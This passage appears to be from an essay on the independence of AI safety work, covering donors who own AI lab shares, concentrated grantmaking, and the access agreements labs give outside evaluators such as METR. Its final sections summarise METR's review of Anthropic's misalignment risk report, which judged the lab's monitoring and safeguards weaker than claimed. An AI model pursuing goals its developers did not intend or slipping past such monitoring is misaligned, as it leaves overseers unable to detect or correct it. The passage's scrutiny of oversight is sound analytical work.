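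Suppose an Anthropic employee with shares worth $10 million funds an auditor. If the auditor publishes a damning report on Anthropic and the shares fall by 5%, the employee loses $500,000. The auditor's director may soften the report without being asked, even though few donors would demand it and many give because they want someone to check their employer. In the discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, someone who had dealt with Sam Bankman-Fried recalled not wanting to insult him even after FTX had collapsed, in case he became powerful again. The same person saw no good way for a movement to court people who are about to become rich and keep its integrity.

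A gift from Moskovitz is some evidence against this worry. Although he had invested in Anthropic, he gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to stop the race that Anthropic is in. We can't predict from a single gift how hundreds of employees will behave, but an owner of lab shares will sometimes fund work that could make those shares worth less.

Concentrated funding is also a problem when the donor has no stake in the labs. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions of dollars to give. If they follow its advice, a researcher whom its staff misjudge will have trouble raising money anywhere, however many donors there are. Muehlhauser would reply that his colleagues have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have private information about how they turned out. That helps them judge familiar kinds of projects, but it helps less with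 new kinds of research that have no track record.

Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, lets donors follow the advice of several evaluators and split the cost of a project with others who want to fund it, without promising money in advance. By late 2026 it had completed one round of grants. The platform spreads funding decisions among more people, but it can't protect the field's funding from a crash in AI shares if most of its donors own them.

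Political opponents have also noticed where the money comes from. Some of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and that helped make AI safety popular. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement. After Anthropic announced its fund, a former White House official circulated a 2010 remark in which Dario Amodei compared how bad the deaths of an adult and an infant are. Safety groups had nothing to do with the remark, but critics may treat those that rely on Anthropic's wealth as part of the same movement.

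### Access to the labs' models

Organisations that test frontier models also need access, which no donor can give them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank to check its books. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors, including METR, followed in November.

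| Agreement | Access | The lab's power over reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic with other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limits on what they can publish |
| OpenAI with its four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

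A lab has good reasons to want some control over a report, which might reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards or give competitors details of its training. But delaying a report can remove much of its value. If an assessor finds a serious fault a week before a model's release and publishes two months later, people will have used the model for seven weeks without knowing about the fault. The agreed scope also matters, because an assessor can't report on what it wasn't allowed to examine.

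Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away because it dislikes their findings. METR, by contrast, has access only if Anthropic agrees. A non-profit that loses a donor can live on its reserves while it looks for another, but it can't save up access to next year's model, which only one company can supply.

METR gave some evidence of its independence in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

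METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. An organisation afraid of losing its access would probably not have written this. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and the review did not threaten a product launch. A harder test would be whether METR would tell Anthropic, shortly before a release, that a model was too dangerous to sell.

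The review also shows that when a company can withhold evidence, readers can't check the conclusions drawn from it. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples left out of the public version. Other researchers have to trust METR about those examples, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR is more believable because it has never accepted payment from frontier labs for its evaluations, but it would lose some of that advantage if lab employees came to provide most of its donations.
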